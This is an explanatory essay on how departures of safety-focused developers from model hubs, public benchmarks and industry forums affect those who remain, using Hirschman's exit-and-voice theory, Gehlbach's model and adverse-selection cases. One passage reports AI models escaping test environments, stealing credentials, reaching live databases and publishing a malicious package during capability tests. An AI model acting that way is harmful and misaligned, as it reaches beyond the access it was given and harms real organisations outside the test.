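# When Safety-Focused Organisations Leave Shared AI Ecosystems: Effects on Those Who Remain

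## What does it mean for a careful organisation to leave a shared AI ecosystem?

The companies that build large AI models compete with each other but also rely on a shared ecosystem. Many of them post models on public download sites, compare their systems on public tests, and meet in industry bodies that agree on safety practices and speak jointly to governments. Nobody owns the whole ecosystem, and much of what it offers comes from voluntary contributions. Several of the more safety-conscious contributors have kept their strongest models off the download sites, moved some of their testing into private environments, or stayed out of initiatives that their competitors joined. This raises an old worry about groups of any kind, which is that if the most demanding members leave, standards may fall among those who stay, and those who left can no longer do much about it.

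### The shared places and their private alternatives

A model hub is a public site where developers post models for others to download. The central one, Hugging Face, hosts more than 200,000 text-generating models (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025, *Beyond the Binary*). A university group or a small firm can download a model from a hub that it could never have afforded to train. Hubs can also set terms of service and take down models that someone has modified for harmful ends. A developer can instead keep a model on machines it controls and let users send requests to it under the developer's rules. It can also limit access to selected users. Through Project Glasswing, for example, Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, lets vetted organisations use its hacking-capable models early to find and fix security flaws, without handing the models over (The Next Web, *Anthropic won’t defend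 open weights*).

A public benchmark is a test that anyone can use to compare models. Some are fixed sets of problems, such as Cybench, a collection of 40 hacking challenges. Others are ongoing contests, such as LMArena, where visitors ask a question and rate the answers from two unnamed models, and the site turns many such votes into a ranking like the one for chess players (Björkegren, 2026, *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*). Public tests let buyers, researchers and governments compare models on the same basis. Most developers use both public tests and tests they commission themselves. Anthropic, for example, started with Cybench in February 2025, added newer public benchmarks as they appeared, and also ran its models in test environments that an outside contractor, Irregular, had built (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). Such environments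 can be more varied than a public problem set, but outsiders cannot usually rerun the test.

An industry forum is a body in which AI organisations agree on practices, share information or speak together to governments. The best-known is the Frontier Model Forum, which Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft founded in 2023. Its members signed an agreement in March 2025 to tell one another about vulnerabilities in their models, threats, and worrying capabilities, according to the Forum's *FMF Information Sharing*. The private alternative to a forum is to write one's own rules and deal with partners one at a time. But the Forum's *Progress Update* describes the exchange among members as confidential, so a developer outside the Forum may well see the Forum itself as the private alternative. The Forum also deals with matters other than safety. In 2026 Google, Anthropic and OpenAI used it to share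 information about rivals who train cheap models on the outputs of expensive ones, as City AM's *US AI firms team up to avoid another Deepseek moment* reported.

### Why released weights cannot be recalled

A model's weights are the numbers it acquires in training, which determine how it responds to a user's input. An open-weight model has weights that anyone can download, run and modify. The developer of a closed model runs it and lets others use it only through a controlled service. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a government-backed scientific review, describes a seven-step scale that runs from models outsiders cannot use, through chat applications and programmable access, to models whose weights, code and training data are all free to use. "Open-source" properly refers to models near the open end of this scale. Most models called open-source are only open-weight, because their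 developers do not release the training data and code.

The difference matters most for safeguards, the training and filters meant to stop a model from helping with harmful tasks. The developer of a closed model can filter every request, watch for abuse and fix a fault for all users at once. Users of an open-weight model run the whole system themselves, so they can leave out the filters or fine-tune the model (train it further on new examples) until it no longer refuses. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, add that even fine-tuning on ordinary data with no harmful intent can weaken the safeguards.

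A developer can always open a closed model later, as Tse and colleagues point out, but cannot undo an open release. A hub can delete a model's page, which puts off casual misusers, but it cannot remove the copies on other people's disks or on other sites. In February 2023 Meta offered its Llama model's weights to approved researchers only, and the weights leaked within about a week. Meta tried for a while to have the copies taken down, and in July it released the successor, Llama 2, for open download. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* further concludes that misuse of open-weight models is a shared international concern, because both the files and the risks cross borders freely.

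A developer that leaves a model hub cannot take back the models it has already shared, whereas one that leaves a forum takes its staff, arguments and vote with it. The models stay in circulation, so those who remain lose only the developer's future work. But the models grow older, and nobody has to install whatever fixes the developer still publishes.

### Four acts that people call leaving

Exit means leaving a group or no longer contributing to it. The alternative is voice, which means trying to change the group from within by complaint, argument or vote. The remainder is the organisations, models and users still in the shared ecosystem after an exit. Commentators on AI describe at least four different acts as leaving.

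The plainest form of exit is withdrawing after taking part, which is rare in AI. Meta's retreat from open-weight release, followed by its return, comes close. Another recent example is xAI, Elon Musk's AI developer, though few would call it careful. It answered earlier rounds of a safety survey by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, but sent no answers in 2026.

More often, an organisation stops contributing without formally leaving anything. OpenAI released its first language model openly, released GPT-2 in stages in 2019 because it feared misuse, and did not release the weights of GPT-3 or its successors. It did not release another open-weight language model until August 2025.

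A careful organisation may also never join a shared effort, rather than join and later leave. In July 2026 Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and others published a letter in defence of open-weight models. Google and OpenAI were missing on the first day but signed over the weekend. According to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026), that left Anthropic as the only leading developer to decline.

Finally, an organisation may help to found a rival body. Three days after the letter, Nvidia launched the Open Secure AI Alliance to build shared security tools around open models. NVIDIA's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance* lists more than a hundred partners, and Cawley (2026), in *Nvidia launches Open Secure AI Alliance*, noted that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were not among them. All three still take part in other joint work through the Frontier Model Forum. OpenAI and Anthropic were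 also founding members of the Coalition for Secure AI, whose launch was covered in SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and others launch AI cybersecurity consortium* (2024). In the same week that it refused to sign the letter, Anthropic joined more than 1,100 employees of AI companies in backing a petition that asked the US government to help develop ways of pacing the technology.

Most of the AI cases fall under the last three headings, which limits what we can learn from them about exit. Measuring the effect of a departure requires comparing the group before and after it. If Anthropic never joined a body, that comparison is impossible, and we can only guess how the body would have behaved with Anthropic as a member. If a developer slowly stops contributing, we can make the comparison, but much else changes over the same period. For example, OpenAI closed its models in the same years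 that they became worth a lot of money. When a rival body starts up, the older ones usually carry on with many of the same members.

### Who counts as careful?

The word "careful" is safest as a description of practice. A careful organisation tests for severe risks before release, publishes the results and limits release accordingly. Outsiders can check at least some of this. The Future of Life Institute tries to do so in its *AI Safety Index* (2026), which uses 37 indicators to assess nine companies and has a panel of seven experts grade them on the evidence. The indicators include whether a company tests for dangerous capabilities, whether independent testers get access before release, and whether its safety rules contain thresholds that trigger a response.

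In the July 2026 results, Anthropic came first with a C+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C. Meta received a D+, the Chinese developers Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a D-, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. So "careful" is a matter of degree, and even the highest grade was not high. How careful a company is can also change over time. The same reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause on their own if their models came near agreed danger thresholds.

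An index like this has weaknesses, some of which the institute admits. It relies mostly on what companies choose to disclose and has to assume that official reports are true. It may also disadvantage developers that release open weights, because one indicator is whether a company prevents fine-tuning from disabling its safeguards, which is very hard to do for weights that anyone can download. But openness does not fully explain the failing grade of Mistral, a French developer of open-weight models. Mistral had not published a full safety framework, which a company can do whether or not it releases its weights.

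Open-weight developers can also be careful. Z.ai, an open-weight developer, wrote Tse and colleagues' risk framework with Concordia AI, a Chinese organisation that works on AI safety. Under the framework, open-weight developers should set lower warning thresholds than closed developers because they cannot intervene after release. But if we define careful organisations by their practice, it matters more whether Z.ai follows the framework than whether it helped write it.

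The label "careful" is also disputed for organisations at the other end of the table. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face. Anthropic then searched 141,006 of its own test runs and found three incidents in which Claude models had got into the systems of real organisations. In one, the model took login credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another, it published a malicious software package, which 15 real machines downloaded and ran. In September, Infosecurity Magazine reported a fourth case that the first search had missed. Meta told Fortune (2026) that one of its models had behaved similarly.

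These incidents count against the label, but they all happened during tests for dangerous capabilities, which a careful organisation is supposed to run. In Anthropic's case, the public knows about them because the company looked for them and published what it found. A developer that never runs such tests will have no incidents of this kind to report. Still, the two victims Anthropic had reached by late July had noticed nothing, and basic checks on the test machines' internet access could have prevented the break-ins, so a company that is careful about what it releases can still be careless about containing what it tests.

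Some critics also doubt the motive. Bill Gurley, a venture capitalist, said Anthropic refused to sign the letter because open weights compete with its business. Fortune (2026) reported that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both Anthropic and OpenAI, resigned in September 2026 and said both companies cared more about beating their competitors than about safety. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied to the commercial charge in a statement published by Anthropic. He said that the company had never asked for a ban on open-weight models, that harmless ones were a public good, and that all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, should undergo mandatory testing. The same suspicion applies to supporters of open weights. According to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026), a company's source of income helps to predict its view of open weights.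 Nvidia, for example, sells more chips when there are more models.

An organisation's motives for leaving can help predict who will leave next, but they matter much less for what happens afterwards. If a company's tests and published findings raised the standard of a shared ecosystem, the ecosystem loses them whether the company left out of conscience or for profit.

### Averages, conduct and total harm

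Suppose a careful developer leaves a shared ecosystem, and the ecosystem looks worse afterwards. This could mean several things, and an invented example helps to distinguish them. Developers A, B and C have 40, 40 and 20 million users, and cause 1, 2 and 9 harmful incidents per million users. A is the careful developer that leaves. Before it leaves, A accounts for 40 incidents, B for 80 and C for 180, which makes 300 incidents among 100 million users, an average of 3 per million.

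| What happens | Incidents from A | From B | From C | Average per million in the shared ecosystem | Total incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before A leaves | 40 | 80 | 180 | 3.00 | 300 |
| A leaves with all its users | 40 | 80 | 180 | 4.33 | 300 |
| A leaves, half its users switch to B | 20 | 120 | 180 | 3.75 | 320 |
| A leaves, half its users switch to C | 20 | 80 | 360 | 5.50 | 460 |
| A leaves with all its users, C grows laxer | 40 | 80 | 200 | 4.67 | 320 |

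If A takes all its users along, the average among those who remain rises from 3 to 4.33, even though no one has behaved differently and no extra incidents have occurred. This is a composition effect, meaning the average changes only because of who left. A behavioural effect is a change in what the remaining members do because others left. In the last row, C no longer looks bad beside a careful member and lets its rate rise from 9 to 10, which leads to 20 more incidents.

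The largest changes come from users moving. Every million who move from A to B add one incident, and every million who move to C add eight. If *b* and *c* are the millions who make each move, and the rates stay the same, the total is 300 + *b* + 8*c*. When half of A's users move to C, the total rises by 160. For worse conduct alone to do as much damage, C's rate would have to rise from 9 to 17. Where users go matters more than the remainder's average, which can fall while the total rises. When half of A's users move to B, the average is 3.75, compared with 4.33 after a clean departure, but the total is 320 instead of 300.

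The example also shows how one exit might lead to another. Suppose that customers or regulators judge everyone in the shared ecosystem by its average. B's rate of 2 incidents per million was somewhat better than the average of 3 before A left. It is much better than the new average of 4.33, so B now has more reason to leave. Economists use the term adverse selection for the tendency of better members to avoid a pool that treats all members alike, and unravelling for a chain of exits in which each departure gives the next-best member a reason to follow. If B also leaves, only C remains, with 9 incidents per million.

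The example assumes that the incident rate depends only on the developer, but it surely depends partly on the users too. People who choose C because it refuses less may be more dangerous than A's former customers who move there. The example also counts every incident equally, although one serious attack could do more harm than hundreds of small ones. For open-weight models, nobody can fill in the table, because a developer that has released its weights can no longer see who uses them or for what.

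## How can losing its most demanding members weaken a group?

In one row of the example of developers A, B and C, C grew laxer once it no longer looked bad beside A. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the development economist Albert Hirschman described another way a departure can lower standards. The book also gave the terms exit and voice their present meaning. Economists mostly trusted competition to discipline a bad firm, because customers would go elsewhere and the firm would either improve or close. Hirschman had come across an organisation that lost customers but neither improved nor closed.

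### From a slip in quality to a lasting decline

His argument starts with an organisation whose work gets somewhat worse. The members who care most about quality notice first. They are also the most effective critics, because they know what has gone wrong and will keep complaining until someone fixes it. They stay and complain if they have nowhere better to go, but are the first to leave when a better alternative exists. The managers then hear fewer complaints just as the work is getting worse, and the pressure that would have made them correct it is gone.

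When something gets worse, the people who value it most can be the first to leave, whereas a price rise first drives away those who barely thought it worth the old price. Suppose a free public school is as good as a private one that charges $5,000 a year, and then the public school's teaching gets worse. One family minds the change as much as losing $6,000 a year, and another as much as losing $1,000. The first family pays for the private school and the second stays, so the public school loses the family that would have fought harder for better teaching. If the only other school were worse than the public one, the first family would stay too.

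Whether a family leaves a declining school depends on money as well as taste. A family that minds the decline just as much as those who leave but can't afford $5,000 has to stay, so the school loses the demanding parents who can afford to go and keeps some of those who can't.

Hirschman thought that exit can sometimes help a firm improve. A firm that loses some of its customers loses income, looks for the cause and often fixes it. This requires some alert customers who leave quickly and some inert ones who stay, because the income from the inert ones gives the firm time to recover. If every customer were alert, the firm could go bankrupt before it found out what was wrong.

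### The Nigerian railway and the public schools

The Nigerian state railway of the 1960s puzzled Hirschman. It was losing freight to trucks, even part of the peanut harvest, which travelled some 800 miles from the north of the country to the ports. A railway should easily beat trucks over that distance. By the usual reasoning, competition should have forced the railway to reform.

Hirschman concluded that the trucks had made reform less likely. The shippers who most needed reliable transport could hire a truck, so they did not need to press the government for politically difficult changes in the railway's management. Their departure cost the railway money, but its managers could count on the treasury to cover the loss. Angry shippers with no other way to move their goods would have been harder to ignore.

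He saw the same pattern in public schools. Parents who move a child to a private school still pay the taxes that fund the public one, so its managers feel little financial pressure. The managers also no longer have to deal with those parents at meetings. Peter Levine, a scholar of civic life, adds that the heads of a large city school system may even welcome such departures, because the workload shrinks and the most troublesome people leave. Levine also points out that managers can't learn why people left, or what would have kept them, by counting departures. They can usually learn this from complaints.

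Hirschman's examples show how a decline could happen and persist, but he had few measurements of whether schools really get worse when demanding parents leave.

### What has to be true for the argument to hold

The argument depends on three conditions, and both of his examples meet them. First, the organisation must be able to survive without the members it loses, because it has a subsidy or its other customers can't leave. Otherwise the departures force it to change or close. Second, the people who leave must have been using voice. When a family that never complained leaves, the school loses a pupil but receives no fewer complaints. The third condition is that nobody takes over as critic. It fails if other parents had kept quiet only because someone else was complaining and now speak up, or if inspectors or journalists keep up the pressure from outside.

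A further condition is that somebody must be able to act on a complaint. The railway had managers and a ministry above them. If nobody is in charge, demanding members have little voice to lose, and the harm from their departure must arise in some other way.

Franzini (2016), in *Efficient Institutions*, built a model in which people sometimes choose exit when voice would have served everyone better, but only under specific circumstances and less generally than Hirschman implied. Beard, Macher and Mayo, in *Market Structure, Quality and Consumer Behavior*, show that in theory more competition could go with either more or fewer complaints, although their data on local telephone service gave Hirschman considerable support.

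### Loyalty and the threat to leave

If the most demanding members always left as soon as something better came along, few organisations would recover through voice. Hirschman attributed the recoveries that do happen to loyalty, an attachment that keeps members from leaving when they otherwise would. A loyal member puts up with a worse organisation for a time and tries to repair it.

The possibility of leaving still matters when members are loyal. Managers listen more carefully to a critic who could leave, and Hirschman held that voice works better when exit is possible. Members therefore need to be able to leave but reluctant to do so. If they leave at the first disappointment, they go without complaining, but managers can ignore their complaints if everyone knows they will stay.

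The political theorist Brian Barry objected in 1974 that loyal members may just as easily suffer in silence as speak up. Hirschman had treated leaving and speaking up as alternatives, but discontented people make two separate choices. They can leave quietly or in public protest, and they can stay and complain or stay silent. Loyalty keeps members from leaving, but it doesn't by itself make them speak up.

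### Gehlbach's model

The political scientist Scott Gehlbach (2006), in *A Formal Model of Exit and Voice*, restated Hirschman's argument as a game between an organisation's leaders and its members. They disagree over a policy *x*, a number from 0 to 1, which gives the members *x* and the leaders 1 − *x*. If the members leave, they get *m* and the leaders get *k*. Because *m* + *k* is less than 1, both sides always prefer some policy to a departure. The surplus, 1 − *m* − *k*, is the amount they would together lose by parting.

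The members move first, by deciding whether to pay a cost *w* to organise. This is what voice means in the model. If they organise, they bargain with the leaders and the two sides split the surplus equally, which gives a policy of *x* = (1 + *m* − *k*)/2. If they don't organise, the leaders make a single offer, and the members either accept it or leave. The leaders then offer no more than the members could get by leaving, so *x* = *m*. It follows that members organise only when half the surplus is worth more than the cost:

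*w* < (1 − *m* − *k*)/2

Some invented numbers show how the parts interact.

| Situation | *m* | *k* | *w* | Do members organise? | Policy *x* | Members' gain after costs | Leaders' gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.25 | Yes | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Members have a better alternative | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.25 | No | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Leaders lose less if members go | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.25 | No | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
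| Loyalty makes leaving more painful | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.25 | Yes | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.55 |
| Loyalty makes organising easier | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.15 | Yes | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.50 |

In the second row, the members stop organising because they have a better alternative. The policy falls from 0.50 to 0.40, further from what they want, but they are better off because they no longer lose 0.25 by organising. The leaders gain too. If *x* were the strictness of a safety rule, both sides would be content with this outcome, and the losers would be outsiders who relied on the rule.

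The same alternative has the opposite effect on members who have already organised. With *m* at 0.4, they would negotiate a policy of 0.60, compared with 0.50 before. Gehlbach uses this to settle an old disagreement, concluding that a good alternative makes people less likely to organise, as Hirschman feared, but gives more bargaining power to those who already have.

The case in the third row resembles the Nigerian railway. When leaders have little to lose from a departure, organised members can get less from them, so fewer members bother to organise. Gehlbach's own example is Russia in the 1990s, where many workers quietly put up with months of unpaid wages. Most of the employers that paid late dominated their local labour market and had little reason to fear that workers would quit.

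The last two rows are relevant to Barry's objection. If loyalty makes leaving more painful, the leaders can offer less, and the members end up with 0.20 instead of 0.25. If loyalty makes organising easier, they end up with 0.35. Hirschman mostly described the first kind, which can produce voice but leaves the members no better off.

Gehlbach then lets the leaders change how hard it is to organise or leave, at some loss to themselves. They always want to make organising harder, because they do better when members have not organised. They may or may not want to make leaving harder, because trapped members accept worse terms but are also more likely to organise. This explains why a government may jail protesters while it lets other critics emigrate.

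Leaders in this model never have a reason to grant voice, since they already know what everyone wants. Real leaders often don't know, and Gehlbach accepts that complaints can then be useful to them. A manager who wants the organisation to do well but can't tell from the inside what is going wrong has good reason to make complaining easy.

The model also can't show what happens when the best critics leave and the others stay, which was what Hirschman worried about most. All its members are identical, and the leaders always offer just enough to keep them, so nobody ever leaves. It does explain why a group might fall silent when its members have somewhere else to go. Gehlbach says a fuller model would need, among other things, differences between members, and notes that leaders might then choose to let the members most likely to complain leave.

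### East Germany, where leaving and protest grew together

For most of its forty years, East Germany fitted Hirschman's original argument. *Nonviolent Struggle and the Revolution in East Germany* (Bleiker, 1993) recounts that more than two and a half million people had left for West Germany by the early 1960s, and that the government built the Berlin Wall in 1961 to stop them. Some emigration continued even after that, and the government pushed some of its loudest opponents out to the West. Apart from an uprising in 1953, which Soviet troops put down, East Germany had little mass protest until 1989. Poland, whose citizens had no rich second Polish state to move to, had a large opposition movement years earlier.

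Then in 1989 both grew at once. Hungary opened its border with Austria on 11 September, and 15,000 East Germans reached the West within three days. In Leipzig, police violently dispersed a crowd of 25,000 on 2 October, but 70,000 people marched a week later and 120,000 the week after that. Erich Honecker, East Germany's leader, resigned on 18 October, and the Berlin Wall opened on 9 November.

Hirschman (1993), in *Exit, Voice, and the Fate of the German Democratic Republic*, accepted that these events followed a more complex pattern than the one he had described in 1970. He had treated exit and voice mainly as alternatives, but here they had brought down a government together. Some demonstrators shouted that they wanted out, and others answered that they were staying. Leipzig activists later told Hirschman that the second slogan meant they would stay even though they didn't like it, or that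 the government would not get rid of them.

The departures could have encouraged protest in several ways. Once the government could no longer stop people from leaving, it looked weak, and protest seemed less dangerous. The departures also showed people how many of their neighbours were unhappy, which had been hard to judge when few dared to say so. Pfaff argues in *Exit Voice Dynamics and the Collapse of East Germany* that the mass flight gave protesters a focal point, an event everyone knew about and could gather around. Leaving probably helped only up to a point, since a town that has lost too many people has few left to march.

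The visibility of the departures matters to all of these explanations. When a family moves away quietly, its neighbours have to guess why. In 1989, by contrast, thousands of people crowded into West German embassies and left on special trains in front of television cameras. Hirschman's 1970 book had already described this sort of exit. An official can resign and publicly state why, and a customer can join a boycott and promise to return if the firm changes. Both leave but continue to use voice, telling those who stay what is wrong.

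East Germany also did not meet the conditions of the original argument. The state could not survive without the people it was losing. By early November they were leaving at about 10,000 a day, according to Bleiker, and hospitals, transport and factories were breaking down. Honecker's successor, Egon Krenz, called the departures a great bloodletting. Enough critics also stayed to replace those who had left.

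It's hard to tell how much the departures contributed, because in the same months the Soviet Union made it clear that it would no longer send troops to rescue its allies, which by itself made protest safer. Exit and voice also didn't repair the state. Many of the dissidents who negotiated with the government wanted a reformed East Germany, but most of the public wanted what West Germany had, and East Germany ceased to exist within a year.

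### Applying the conditions to hubs, benchmarks and forums

Hirschman's conditions can serve as a checklist for the shared places in AI. The answers below are inferences from how each place works, not measurements.

| Condition for a Hirschman-style decline | Model hub | Public benchmark | Industry forum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone inside can act on complaints | Partly: the owner controls pages and terms, but not how developers train their models | Varies: a live contest has an operator, an old problem set may have nobody | Yes: the members and staff decide on its practices |
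| The careful members were using voice | Often not: most simply post models | Sometimes, for example by reporting faulty questions | Usually: members are there to argue and agree |
| The place can survive without them | Yes: many other developers post there | Yes, while enough others still report scores | Less certain if it has few members |
| Nobody replaces them as critics | Unlikely: anyone can download a model and test it | Unlikely if the problems are public | Likely if the discussions are confidential |

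A forum fits the argument best because it has people who can change a rule in response to a complaint, and because outsiders can't easily replace a critic that leaves, since they don't know what the members discuss. The main doubt is whether a small forum could do without a leading developer. If it couldn't, the threat to leave would give the developer considerable leverage, and the other members might make concessions to keep it.

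This explanation fits a model hub much less well. Hugging Face's managers can hear complaints, but the safety of the models on it depends mostly on thousands of separate developers who don't answer to one another. When a careful developer stops posting models there, the hub loses a well-tested product and perhaps an example for others to copy. The exit does little to reduce pressure on careless developers, who may never have heard from the careful one. If standards on a hub fall after such an exit, the cause is more likely to be the changed mix of models, or users moving to riskier ones, than the loss of a critic.

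Benchmarks lie somewhere in between. The operators of LMArena, the voting site, can change its rules when a developer complains. The researchers who wrote a fixed problem set can correct it too, but they may have moved on to other work and left no one to act on complaints. A developer that stops using such a test without saying why also withholds what it knows about the test's faults. If it publishes them when it leaves, others can repair the test or stop relying on it.

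A rich developer has an alternative to each of these places. It can run its own service, pay for private tests and deal directly with governments. A small, careful developer that can't afford any of this has to stay, like the family without $5,000, and may be the remaining critic there.

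## When does one departure set off others?

Hirschman worried about groups that lose their critics. A departure can also harm a group in which nobody ever complained, if outsiders judge every member by the group's average. That was why developer B had more reason to leave once A had gone. The economist George Akerlof used the market for used cars to show how far such a chain of departures can go.

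### Akerlof's used cars

Someone who has driven a car for a year knows fairly well whether it is sound or a "lemon" (a bad car). Buyers can't tell, so good and bad cars sell for the same price. That price reflects the average car on offer, which is worth less than a good one, so people with good cars tend to keep them. Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, compared this to Gresham's law, that bad money drives out good. He added that the comparison is imperfect because people can presumably tell good money from bad, whereas only the seller knows the quality of the car.

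In his model, the quality of cars is spread evenly between 0 and 2. Owners value a car at its quality and buyers value it at one and a half times its quality, but buyers can't see the quality of a particular car. At any price *p*, owners offer only the cars whose quality is *p* or less, so the average quality on offer is *p*/2. Buyers value an average car at 3*p*/4, which is less than the price. At a price of 2, for example, all the cars are for sale, but buyers will pay only 1.5. At 1.5, owners withdraw the best quarter of the cars, and buyers will pay only 1.125. The same happens at every price, so no cars are sold. If buyers could see the quality, every car would be sold, with an average gain of half a unit per car.

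In insurance, customers know more about their own health than the insurer does. An insurer that charges everyone the same price has to set it high enough to cover its average costs. The healthiest customers drop out because the price is too high for them to benefit, which raises the average cost of those who remain. The insurer then raises the price, and the next-healthiest drop out. Akerlof used this to explain why Americans over 65 had such trouble buying medical insurance at any price. In a 1956 survey of 2,809 families, 63% of people aged 45 to 54 had hospital insurance, compared with 31% of those over 65. These figures are only suggestive, since many people also lost their cover when they stopped working.

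### Five developers on a hub

The same reasoning applies to a model hub if outsiders judge everyone on it by the average. Suppose five developers post models there, with care scores of 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2. Being on the hub also has a benefit, such as reaching more users, worth the same number of points to each developer. A developer stays if the average is at least its own score minus the benefit.

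| Developers on the hub | Average | Gap between the best developer and the average |
|---|---|---|
| 10, 8, 6, 4, 2 | 6 | 4 |
| 8, 6, 4, 2 | 5 | 3 |
| 6, 4, 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 4, 2 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 |

The departures stop at the first row where the gap is no larger than the benefit. With a benefit of 2, the developer at 10 leaves, then the one at 8, and the average settles at 4. With a benefit of 1, only the developers at 4 and 2 remain. With a benefit of 5, nobody leaves. No developer changes its conduct in any of these cases, so any fall in the average is a composition effect, caused entirely by who has left.

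Each departure lowers the average by 1 but the best remaining score by 2, so the gap between them narrows until a fixed benefit covers it. In Akerlof's market, the gain from selling a car is half its quality, and that gain shrinks as the better cars disappear. It therefore stays smaller than the gap, and the market empties.

A chain can also start with a departure that has nothing to do with the average. Suppose the hub is worth 5 points to the developer at 10 and 2 points to each of the others, so all five stay. If a new owner then withdraws the developer at 10, the average drops to 5, and the developer at 8 leaves too because it would accept an average no lower than 6. Had the hub been worth 3 points to the others, the developer at 8 would have stayed and nobody else would have left. So a departure spreads when the next-best member was already close to leaving, and outsiders can rarely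 observe how close a member is.

### A health plan that collapsed

*Paying for Health Insurance* (Cutler and Reber, 1998) traces a complete chain of this kind among Harvard University employees. Harvard offered one generous health plan with a wide choice of doctors and several cheaper plans with a narrower choice. The generous plan cost about $800 a year more, but for years Harvard paid most of the difference, so an individual paid only about $280 more for it. A steady 20% or so of employees chose it. In 1995 Harvard began to contribute the same amount whichever plan an employee picked, which corresponds to cutting the benefit of membership in the hub example.

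Unions representing about 3,000 of the roughly 10,000 full-time employees did not accept the change until 1996, which gave Cutler and Reber a comparison group. In 1995 the generous plan's share fell by four percentage points among employees under the new rule and hardly changed among the rest. Employees who left the plan were 46 years old on average, four years younger than those who stayed.

The plan now had older and sicker members and lost money, so the insurer raised the plan's price by about 16% after inflation. The extra amount a family paid for the generous plan rose from about $500 in 1994 to about $2,000 in 1996, and enrolment fell to 8%. The people who left at the end of 1995 had spent 20% less than the plan's average on care that year, while those who stayed had spent 11% more. The plan lost money again in 1996, and Harvard and the insurer agreed to drop it.

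Harvard and the insurer had information about who was likely to need care, because they knew every employee's age, and age explained a large part of the selection. The chain started anyway because Harvard's contribution did not vary with age. According to Cutler and Reber, this had the same effect as if nobody had known the employees' ages. Outsiders may therefore set off unravelling if they treat all members alike, even when they can tell them apart.

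The gap between two groups can also widen when nobody moves between them. *Adverse Selection and Adverse Retention*, which used data on public employees in Massachusetts, found that people who stayed in the same health plan also widened the cost gaps between plans as they aged. This affected prices about 60% as much as adverse selection did. Models that remain on a hub age too, so a fall in their average standard does not prove that careful developers have left.

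### A market that held

Harvard's employees could leave the generous plan and still have insurance. Critics of New York State's 1993 reform predicted that healthy people would give up insurance altogether. The state had introduced community rating for individuals and small firms, so each insurer had to charge everyone the same for a given plan, whatever their age, sex or health. One insurer raised its price for single men under 30 by 170%. Over the next two years enrolment fell by 2.4%, and the people who still had insurance were older on average.

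Buchmueller and DiNardo (2002), in *Did Community Rating Induce an Adverse Selection Death Spiral?*, checked whether the reform was to blame. They used national survey data from 1987 to 1996 to compare New York with Pennsylvania, which had no such reform, and Connecticut, which had a milder one. They also compared small firms with large ones, which the reform did not cover. The insured population had aged in almost the same way in all three states.

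For 1991 to 1996, the period they trusted most, they found practically no effect on coverage, with a margin of error of nearly three percentage points either way. Over the full ten years they estimated a fall of 1.6 points, which could be due to chance. The fall was also concentrated among workers over 40, whereas unravelling should have driven out young workers first. Their data end about three years after the reform, so they could have missed a slower decline.

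The reform did change which insurance people had. In New York, the share of small firms offering cheaper plans with a restricted choice of doctors more than doubled, rising about 23 percentage points more than in the other two states. As at Harvard, a chain of exits seems to have moved people from generous plans to cheaper ones without leaving them uninsured.

For a model hub, this means we should also ask where a departing developer goes. If it offers the same models through its own service, the hub's average falls, but most users can still use those models. Users who needed the weights themselves or can't pay for the service lose the most.

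### When the best risks are the keenest members

In the hub example, membership is worth the same to everyone, so the most careful developer always has the strongest reason to leave. Real groups may not work like this. In *Multiple Dimensions of Private Information*, Finkelstein and McGarry (2006) studied US long-term care insurance, which covers costs such as nursing home stays. Their main sample was 5,072 older people, 11% of whom were insured. In 1995 interviewers asked them how likely they were to move to a nursing home within five years, and 16% eventually did.

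People who thought they were likely to need a nursing home were more likely to enter one, even after Finkelstein and McGarry allowed for insurers' predictions. They were also more likely to have insurance, as adverse selection theory predicts. Yet insured people as a group were no more likely to enter a nursing home than the uninsured.

This seems to be because insurance also attracted wealthy and cautious people, who needed less care. After the same adjustment for insurers' predictions, people who always wore a seat belt were about 5 percentage points more likely to have insurance and 3 points less likely to enter a nursing home. Across the whole sample, such people roughly offset the high-risk customers. Among the 1,504 people who were both wealthy and healthy enough to qualify easily for insurance, the insured were about 3 points less likely to enter a home than the uninsured, the opposite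 of the usual prediction.

The evidence that caution causes this pattern is weaker than the evidence for the pattern itself. When Finkelstein and McGarry controlled for everything on the insurers' application forms, the link between wearing seat belts and entering nursing homes became too weak to distinguish from chance. Finkelstein, McGarry and Sufi also found, in *Dynamic Inefficiencies in Insurance Markets*, that people who dropped their long-term care policies turned out to be lower risks than similar people who kept them.

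A careful AI developer may likewise benefit more from a shared ecosystem than a careless one, perhaps because it wants early warning of other companies' security problems or a say in the rules. Suppose that in the hub example each developer's benefit is half its own score, so the most careful developer gets 5 and the least careful gets 1. The average benefit is 3, and nobody leaves. If every developer instead gets 3, the one with a score of 10 leaves. The total benefit is the same in both cases, so its distribution affects who leaves.

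### When a group loses its moderates

Beliefs may shift in a similar way. Some cults seem to become more fanatical after a prophecy fails. The usual explanation is that members who have given up their property for a belief can't bear to admit that they were wrong, so each becomes more fanatical. In *Evaporative Cooling of Group Beliefs*, the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) suggested that the doubters may leave first, which makes the group's average belief more extreme even if no one changes their mind. He compared the doubters to the fastest atoms in a trapped gas, which take more than their share of the energy when they escape and leave the rest colder.

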